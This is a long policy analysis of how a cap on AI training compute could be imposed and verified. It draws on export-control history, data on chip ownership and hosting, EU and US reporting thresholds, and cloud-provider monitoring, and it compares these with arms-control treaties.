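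The country quota covered all three years combined, and chips shipped before 2025 did not count toward it. BIS would normally approve licenses until a country reached its quota and then refuse them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that every country in the group had the same quota. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same basic quota as Malta, with about half a million. The naval ratio reflected the size of each fleet, but the chip quotas, although unequal between groups, did not vary with a country's size within the middle group.

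Small orders needed no license and did not count toward the country's quota. The White House said this exemption would cover the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals. To keep a company from splitting a large order, BIS added up everything that went to the same ultimate owner in a year, across all suppliers and shipments. Unrelated buyers still counted separately, so thirty of them could together import 51,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the whole national quota.

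These quotas limited how many chips a country could import, and they would have been a poor substitute for a compute cap. At half their peak speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 47 days. Even the 1,700 chips in a small order could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two weeks or 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months. Researchers have proposed setting a cap within a range that includes both 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

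### Conditions for cloud providers

Large cloud providers could avoid the country quotas by getting BIS's approval in advance. A provider from the top group could win worldwide approval if it met strict security standards and kept its chips within certain shares:

- no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the top group
- no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group
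- for American providers, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

An American provider with a million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least half of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 7 percent of its total, or 70,000, in any one of them, so placing all 250,000 would have required at least four countries. 70,000 chips would have exceeded a middle-group country's own quota. Such a country could therefore host a large amount of computing power more easily if an American company owned it.

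Companies from the middle group could apply for approval in one country at a time. Their allowance was to grow eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, and it did not count against the host country's quota either. But the host country's government might first have to reach an arrangement with the US government.

The approved providers also faced something close to a compute cap. It applied to models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations and whose parameters the developer kept private. Providers needed permission from BIS to train such a model outside the top group, or to rent out chips anywhere to a company from outside the group for that purpose. Without permission, an American provider could have trained one in Texas for a French company, but not for an Indian one. It could also have fine-tuned an existing model of this kind in India, as long as this took no more than 25 percent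 of the operations used in the original training. The restrictions did not apply to inference.

Unlike the 150-kiloton limit, the threshold could also rise as the technology advanced, but it could not fall. BIS did not control a model if training it took less computation than a developer would need to match the best openly published model. The threshold did not restrain American developers at home.

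BIS would have enforced all this through the providers. They would have had to report twice a year on the chips at each site, let officials review their records on site, and pay for an outside security assessment every year. National operators would also have had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers. A provider that broke the conditions could have lost its approval worldwide and its access to new chips.

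### Objections and rescission

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, so companies in the same single market would have bought chips under two sets of rules. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also complained about being placed in the middle group.

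Nvidia argued that the White House had drafted the rule in secret and that it would weaken American companies without making anyone safer. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, protested that the government had rushed it out days before a change of president. Microsoft later warned that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not be sure of getting American chips. But the AI developer Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a tighter small-order exemption.

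Nvidia and Microsoft had obvious commercial reasons to object, since the quotas would have limited their sales. But the concern about Chinese suppliers was reasonable in the long run. Quotas on a product work only while buyers cannot find an alternative elsewhere, and they give those buyers a reason to help a competitor grow.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That week Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group, and announced agreements on large AI data centers there. Governments that mattered to Washington could now bargain individually for more chips.

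### Export controls at the end of 2026

The US formally rescinded the 2025 quotas only in November 2026, in a rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule removed the worldwide license requirement, the controls on model parameters and the approval scheme for cloud providers. There are no longer equal quotas for a middle group or fixed shares for American providers.

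Before the new rule, the United States required licenses for advanced chips going to about 40 countries, and to companies based in China and other embargoed countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so a buyer's location matters less if its owner is American. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless the transaction involves only preapproved companies, according to Holland & Knight.

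The other main control is the license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies or customers from the other embargoed countries. It applies when a supplier knows that a data center gives them access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), several sites count together if they share computing resources or workloads. This rule serves the same purpose as the two-kilometer circle in the test ban treaty's 1990 protocol. But a company could still rent less than the threshold from each of several unconnected providers. Even one data center at the threshold could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month at half speed.

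The control can also reach chips already abroad. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license or may face export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Commerce Department has said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American pressure may therefore produce, without a treaty, some of the national reporting that a compute treaty would need.

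The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export. BIS had also backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. A foreign data center that loses its supply of chips might challenge the rule on that ground.

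### A negotiated ratio and an imposed quota

Japan agreed to its smaller share in 1922 and could have refused it, but the United States set quotas for India and Poland in 2025 without asking for their consent. Governments in the middle group could double their quotas by giving Washington assurances, but they could not negotiate the starting figure. The United States also gave up much less in 2025 than in 1922, when it scrapped battleships, stopped work on new ones and agreed not to fortify Guam or the Philippines. The AI Diffusion Rule did not limit the United States' own chips or training runs, and its 50 percent requirement kept more of the world's computing power on American soil.

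The chip quota was easier to enforce than the naval treaty. The treaty depended on five governments watching one another, and the only real penalty for leaving was that the others could start building again. BIS could act against companies directly and cut off a product they could not easily replace. It did not have to wait for dozens of parliaments to pass laws, as the chemical convention did. A compute cap could use the same leverage if the countries that design and make AI chips agreed to supply only those that complied, though this would not make the suppliers themselves comply.

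The naval ratio was in force for more than 13 years, from August 1923 to the end of 1936, and ended because the weaker side stopped accepting it. The US government withdrew its chip quotas before anyone had to comply with them. The middle-group countries had no vote on the rule, but American companies that wanted to sell to them had influence in Washington. A country can impose a limit without the consent of the countries under it, but the limit still needs domestic support, which can disappear after one election.

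A negotiated ratio for computing power would become outdated much faster than the naval ratios did. Under the Washington treaty, a navy normally had to keep a battleship for twenty years before replacing it, so shares based on the fleets of 1921 stayed roughly realistic for a decade. AI companies add and replace chips far faster, and BIS planned an eightfold increase for national operators in about two years. A ratio based on the chips each country has today would soon look as unfair to a fast-growing country as three fifths did to Japan, so the parties would need to agree in advance on how the shares would change.

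They would also need a different rule for leaving. Two years' notice was useful in 1934 because a battleship took longer than that to build, so the other powers could respond before the first new Japanese ship was ready. A country that already had enough chips could finish a training run above the cap within weeks or months of leaving.

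## Who owns, rents and hosts AI chips, and who could exceed a cap

Private companies own most of the world's AI chips, and five American companies own about 70 percent of the total computing power. Some developers of the largest models rent nearly all their chips. A compute cap would have to bind both owners and renters, in dozens of countries.

### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public figures on who owns AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute that bases its estimates on chip makers' accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten use these figures to estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips.

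Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) describes about 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5 percent of the total, and *Largest AI Data Center* compares 5.2 million working H100-equivalents with the 20.2 million. The number of physical chips is different because, for example, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

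| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 77.7% |
| Companies based in China, as a group | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 16.6% |

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the total in the first row. Epoch AI estimates that these five had 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

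The last row includes smaller cloud providers that specialize in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, as well as research laboratories and companies that buy chips for their own use. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Governments own a small and shrinking share of AI computing power. In a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that industry's share of the computing power rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues say in *AI Supercomputers* that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

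Many governments now support "sovereign AI" projects to build computing power at home. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts more new infrastructure projects of this kind in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Epoch AI finds that sovereign AI projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but that companies appear to own most of the chips in them. A government that has paid for a data center may therefore still have to regulate a private company to keep training there under a cap, whereas the US and Soviet governments that signed the test ban treaty in 1974 ran their nuclear tests themselves.

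### Several roles in one data center

The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which makes it the second largest that Epoch AI tracks. Oracle owns the chips. It is also the operator, which *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) defines as a company that runs a data center or provides its cloud service. OpenAI is the tenant because it rents the chips, and the developer because it builds AI models. The United States is the host state.

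Under a cap, OpenAI would decide how large to make a training run in Abilene. Oracle could cut off OpenAI's access to the chips, and the US government could order either company to stop.

Some arrangements are more complicated than the one at Abilene. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns a data center called Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists its competitor Anthropic as the user. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud providers and then rents them out to its own customers. Outside investors may own part of a data center through a joint venture. The tenant named in ByteDance's Norwegian lease was a Singaporean subsidiary.

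Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, whoever owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
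| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Mostly its own |

These estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30 percent of the world total. The rest served other cloud customers, advertising systems and many smaller users.

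Even the leading developers use most of their computing power for work other than large training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for inference and the other half for research and development. Epoch AI found that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

### Countries that host AI data centers

Oxford researchers found AI chips in 132 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centers) across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of these countries had chips suitable for training. Deloitte, a consultancy, gives 34 countries for what appears to be the same research, and reports that American and Chinese companies manage 90 percent of the computing power.

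The count covers only public clouds, whose chips outside customers can rent. It would miss a country whose only AI data center belonged to a company like Meta, which had no cloud business when Epoch AI compiled its figures. So there are probably more than 33 host countries, though a few of them have most of the world's computing power. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) places more than 90 percent of leading firms' projected AI capacity in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

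Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who made an early map of public cloud chips, assume that states that host AI chips are better placed to regulate AI than states that don't. But the operator's home government may also have power over those chips, as Singapore's might in the Malaysian example.

Richardson and colleagues studied how often these two states differ, using public sources up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56 percent.

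Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the total by value, which Richardson and colleagues think is an underestimate because Chinese projects are poorly documented. They could not identify an operator for projects worth 36 percent of the investment. Their figures are a rough guide at best, because they cover data centers of all kinds and predate much of the recent AI construction.

Even so, a compute cap could cover many data centers in countries that refused to join, if the United States joined and regulated its companies abroad. Verification would be easier in those countries, but their governments might object to American companies enforcing a treaty they had rejected.

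### How many owners could exceed each cap

The number of actors that checkers need to worry about depends on how many chips it takes to exceed the cap. The calculation is

H100-equivalents needed = cap ÷ (operations per second × utilization × seconds)

where utilization is the share of a chip's full speed that a training run achieves in practice. At 16-bit precision, 40 percent utilization and a run of 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, one H100-equivalent performs

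989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore needs about 325 H100-equivalents, and every tenfold increase in the cap requires ten times as many.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues propose 10^24 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) both propose 10^27 FLOP.

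The comparison gives 10^25 as a strict limit for the fourth proposal, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions it only as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals. There it is an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

By Epoch AI's ownership figures, at most 19 owners could exceed a cap of 10^27 in 90 days, which would take about 325,000 H100-equivalents. Six owners, the five large American companies and SpaceXAI, each have more than that. The Chinese companies and the other owners share about 4.48 million, so at most 13 of them could have 325,000 each.

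The true number is probably much lower, because some owners in this second group are far larger than others. Suppose the largest owner has about 490,000 H100-equivalents, the second-largest has half as many, the third-largest has a third as many, and so on down to owners with 100. Together they would have about 4.48 million. The estimates in the table use this assumption and include the six largest owners.

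| Cap in FLOP | Proposal | H100-equivalents for a 90-day run | Owners with enough, estimate | Owners with enough, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 325 | 1,500 | 13,800 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues (as an example) | 3,250 | 160 | 1,400 |
| 10^26 | None of the four | 32,500 | 20 | 143 |
| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 325,000 | 7 | 19 |

The estimates for the lower caps could easily be wrong by a factor of several, since nobody has published a full list of small owners. They also assume that an owner can use all its chips together on one run, which is unrealistic for chips scattered over many sites. Other assumptions may make the estimates too low. A developer willing to wait a year would need only a quarter as many chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that, as far as its staff know, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which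 would halve the number of chips needed.

Renting adds many more actors who could exceed a cap. OpenAI and Anthropic don't own most of the chips they use, but both use more than enough to exceed 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. At the low end, renting 325 chips for 90 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $2.1 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford.

The highest proposed caps would not have prevented any publicly known training run. In mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is half the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* but 500 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose.

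However, those two proposals also limit hardware speed, and these limits are stricter. Miotti and colleagues would allow at most 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,100 H100s at 16-bit precision, and Aguirre would allow at most 10^20, or about 101,000 H100s. If the speed limit applies to all the chips in one run, a developer at 40 percent utilization would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP under the lower limit and more than nine months under the higher one. On the same assumptions about ownership, about 55 owners have enough chips to exceed the lower limit and ten have enough to exceed the higher one.

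### What outsiders can see

The treaty's 1990 protocol named three test sites. Epoch AI tracked 99 AI data centers in late November 2026 and estimates that its database covers only 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence range of 30 to 78 percent.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a much lower figure, 15 percent. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large sites in the United States. By March 2026 the share was 26 percent, and by September it was 44 percent across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The share grew as the researchers added sites, so the original 15 percent reflects how much they had covered by then and is a poor measure of how much outsiders can find.

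Researchers look for sites in news reports, planning documents and satellite images. A large AI data center is hard to mistake for a warehouse because it needs cooling equipment, backup generators and a connection to the power grid. They also use the cooling equipment to estimate how many chips a site holds. The method has worked in China, where Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest site it tracks.

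Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection becomes much harder below that size. They acknowledge that this threshold depends on a single study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also think a determined owner might hide a site with 10,000 or more, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

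On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Satellite images would therefore help to check a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, because a run that large needs a facility well above the threshold or several smaller ones. A facility that could exceed a cap of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP might be too small to find this way. A lower cap would stop more training, but checking it would depend much more on records, inspectors and informants.

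Even after a data center has been found, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell which company uses it, or how much of it, because rental deals are often secret. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union knew which government was responsible for every explosion in Nevada or Semipalatinsk.

Checking would also get harder as better algorithms forced the parties to lower the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise it regularly. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model halved every year, a cap of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^25 in a little over three years. On the table's estimates, the number of owners with enough chips to exceed the cap would then rise from about 20 to 160, even if none of them bought another chip.

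Owners are also buying more chips. Epoch AI calculates that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. At that rate, a company with 40,000 H100-equivalents would pass 325,000 in about a year and a half. More actors would therefore become able to exceed a cap even if the parties never lowered it.

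### Chip factories in place of test sites

The many AI data centers depend on a small number of factories. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

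The parties to a compute cap could therefore declare chip factories instead of test sites. Inspectors would record every new AI chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. The parties would refuse to send chips or chip-making machines anywhere else, and would stop production at any factory where tracking was impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten think these measures would be technically sufficient today, because nobody can secretly build a factory for the most advanced chips. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production altogether.

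This is a good answer to the problem of numbers, because inspectors at a few factories could learn about millions of chips before they spread to thousands of owners. Tracking would also still work if the cap were lowered and a violator needed fewer chips, since inspectors would follow every chip. However, Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal and commercial obstacles. A halt in production would also hurt every buyer of AI chips, including companies that only run inference.

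But a cap would apply to training, which happens after the chips leave the factory. An inspector at TSMC could count the chips shipped to Texas, but would not know whether the buyer later used them for one run of 10^27 FLOP or a thousand runs of 10^24. Someone would still have to check how the chips were used after installation.

Factory records would also start too late to cover the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, after further tracing, on the order of a million of these would remain unaccounted for. If they were H100-equivalents controlled by one owner, they could complete three runs of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. The parties would need to find them when the agreement began, using the methods that work poorly for small sites.

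Sellers can lose track of new chips too. Grunewald and Fist, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimated that smugglers moved more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024 despite American export controls. Inspectors who followed each chip to its data center would make smuggling harder, but only if every country along the route cooperated.

China is also developing its own supply of AI chips. During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Monitors at TSMC would not see chips made in Chinese factories, so China would have to admit inspectors to those factories as well.

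## What present law asks of AI developers and cloud providers

Inspectors could count the chips leaving a factory, but a government would still have to find out how companies used them. A state that promised to keep every training run under a cap would need to learn of large runs before they ended, check their size, and stop any that exceeded the cap. The European Union has a law that gives it early notice of large runs. The US government had a reporting rule for about fifteen months before dropping it. None of the main AI laws lets an official stop a training run merely because it is too large.

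### The EU threshold and its two-week notice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also put a model below the threshold in this class if it is equally capable.

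The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The act sets no formula for doing so, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10^26 FLOP. A threshold for extra scrutiny has to rise as training runs grow, or it will cover too many ordinary models, whereas a cap would have to fall. The EU figure could therefore diverge from any cap the EU agreed to.

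Under *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. According to a recital of the act, in the copy hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers can tell before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. A company that reserved chips for a three-month run should therefore notify the Commission long before the run ends. This is less notice than the 200 days in the 1990 protocol, but it would leave time to object.

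The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission decides whether to accept this, and it must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. Other governments could use the list to check a developer's other statements, though the Commission may leave out trade secrets.

The EU AI Act binds companies that put models on the EU market, wherever they trained them. A Californian company that trains a model in Texas must notify the Commission if it plans to sell the model in Europe, but a company that trains one in Finland only for customers in Asia would generally not have to. The 1974 treaty instead tied each state's promise to its own territory. To implement a compute cap, the EU would need another rule covering training inside its borders, regardless of what the developer planned to do with the model.

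### How a developer counts its operations

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should generally count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a company generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests or failed experiments, even if its engineers learned from them.

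A developer can also leave out the original training of a larger model that it uses to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. This makes sense for the AI Act, because the larger model may have to meet the same obligations separately. Under a cap, it could become a loophole, because a company in a member state could distill a forbidden model trained in a country outside the treaty and count only the computation for the smaller model.

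The Commission accepts total compute calculated either with the formula based on parameters and tokens or from the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and how long they ran. The guidelines apply the second method to a model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With the chips running at half of full speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold.

A developer's estimate must, in its best judgment, be accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. If it reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25, above the threshold of 10^25. Some seismologists hoped for about the same accuracy in measuring explosions at a calibrated Soviet test site, and the two superpowers argued for years over readings within that margin. The parties to a cap of 10^25 FLOP could avoid similar disputes by treating any report above 7.7 × 10^24 as a possible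 violation, but developers would then lose almost a quarter of the compute the cap allowed.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, although developers whose models were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the Commission can't otherwise know how a company trained a model.

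If the documents are not enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts under *Article 92*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Evaluators may get the model's parameters, its source code and access to the computers that host it, up to the level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. By contrast, the 1990 protocol let the host of a nuclear test keep a copy of everything the inspectors recorded.

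These powers are strong, but most are for judging whether a finished model is dangerous. The computers that host a model may not be the ones that trained it, and its parameters alone don't show how many operations its training took. To check a FLOP figure, the Commission would have to ask the developer for records such as invoices from its cloud provider. Article 91 doesn't mention asking the cloud provider. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

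Employees might reveal a false figure or an unreported training run, since an engineer would know about a run that looked like any other activity from outside the building. The Commission can interview company staff, as KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The same report put the AI Office's expansion at 38 people, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* says a panel of 60 independent scientists will support enforcement.

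The maximum fine is 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*. A company with annual sales of €20 billion could therefore owe €600 million. That is a serious penalty even for a company that spends hundreds of millions on one model, unlike the original $25,000 fine in the American chemical weapons law.

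The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under *Article 93*. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But the article lists no power to halt training. The Commission might try to stop a training run to reduce a risk, but it would first need an evaluation that raised serious concern. Crossing 10^25 FLOP wouldn't be enough, because a developer that has notified the Commission is allowed to exceed that threshold.

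So far, the Commission has used its powers cautiously. It calls talks with developers its "first tool of choice", with formal measures to follow if talks fail. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set was about the size of training runs.

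### American laws with a threshold of 10^26

American rules have used a threshold ten times as high. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report to the Commerce Department if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Pistillo and colleagues call it the first working example of a compute threshold. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

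California tried to go further with SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might train such a model, and to be able to shut down those customers' computing.

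He signed a narrower law a year later, and New York followed with the RAISE Act.

| Measure | Status | Compute test | Money test | Reports go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26 operations | None | US Commerce Department |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 operations | Training cost above $100 million | California attorney general |
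| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | California Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | An office in the state's financial regulator |

Both state laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Each state's attorney general can sue violators. Neither law requires a developer to announce a training run in advance or report its total FLOP, so officials could not use these laws to find a run above a cap while it was under way.

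The revenue test creates another gap. It spares small businesses paperwork, but a new company with billions from investors and hardly any sales could train a model above 10^26 operations and still avoid the main duties. This may be acceptable in a transparency law, but a compute cap with the same test would let companies with low revenue exceed the limit.

The federal government still reviews some leading models. ARI, an American advocacy group, and its allies asked Trump in their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to publish the voluntary framework that supports his executive order of June 2. Companies take part by choice and the terms were secret, so another state could not count on this process to reveal a forbidden training run.

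### Registration in China

China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies to register public services that can influence public opinion, regardless of how much computation the models use. A company that offers such a service, such as a chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator is mainly concerned with what the service might tell people. A company that trains a very large model only for its own research does not have to register it under these rules.

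In March 2024, some Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law with special rules for foundation models that reach "a certain level" in compute, parameters or scale of use. The draft, which Pistillo and colleagues cite, sets no numerical threshold and is not law.

Although China has no threshold, Beijing might still be able to stop a Chinese company's training run, because it has many ways to pressure companies, including private instructions. But other parties to a cap would want to know which companies had to report, and to whom, and a private instruction would give them nothing to check.

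### The rules for companies that rent out chips

Cloud providers could report on a training run separately from the developer. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would also have required them to report any foreign customer that used their chips to train a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks.

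The proposal relied on two executive orders. Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, and Biden ordered the reports on AI training in 2023. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order. Even the full proposal would have left out the largest known customers, because it covered only foreign ones. For example, Oracle would not have had to report OpenAI's training runs in Texas.

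The United States requires a license for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, which gives the data centers' operators a reason to identify their customers. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over rented chips. Both measures concern who may use the chips, so they would help with a compute cap only if the government also collected information on how much computing each customer used. The same is true of the conditions for cloud providers in the abandoned 2025 chip rule.

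Customers who want to avoid an identity check can look for a provider that does not do one, or split their work among several. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. Providers would not need to read the customer's data or code. To catch a customer who uses several providers, somebody would have to collect all the counts and match the names, including those of subsidiaries.

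### What a provider can tell about a customer's work

A cloud provider already keeps most of the records it would need for such a count. It knows what type of chips a customer has rented, how many, for how long, and how they are connected. It can also measure the electricity they draw and the data that moves between them. Providers collect this information for billing and to detect fraud.

A cloud provider normally does not know what a customer is computing. It can't tell from a bill how many parameters a model has, or whether the customer began training it somewhere else. Power use gives a clue, because training keeps chips busy for long periods. BLOOM, a language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. But a climate simulation can also run for weeks at high power.

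Software classifiers can combine several of these measurements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that such classifiers identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody had systematically tested them on customers trying to disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer spreads training over several providers.

Even 95 percent accuracy would leave many mistakes. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of them training, and the software classifies 95 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag about 48 of the training jobs, but also about 48 of the 950 other jobs, so about half the warnings would be false. That would be tolerable if an inspector could check each warning in an hour, but not if every warning stopped a customer's work.

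The H100 also contains counters that record its operations. They could in principle supply the missing number, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software could interfere with them.

Without a trustworthy counter, a provider can still work out the most that a customer could have computed. One H100 at full speed performs about 3.56 × 10^18 operations an hour at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. The Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the precision, and the provider may not know which format a customer used. It therefore has to assume the faster one:

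maximum FLOP = H100-hours × 7.12 × 10^18

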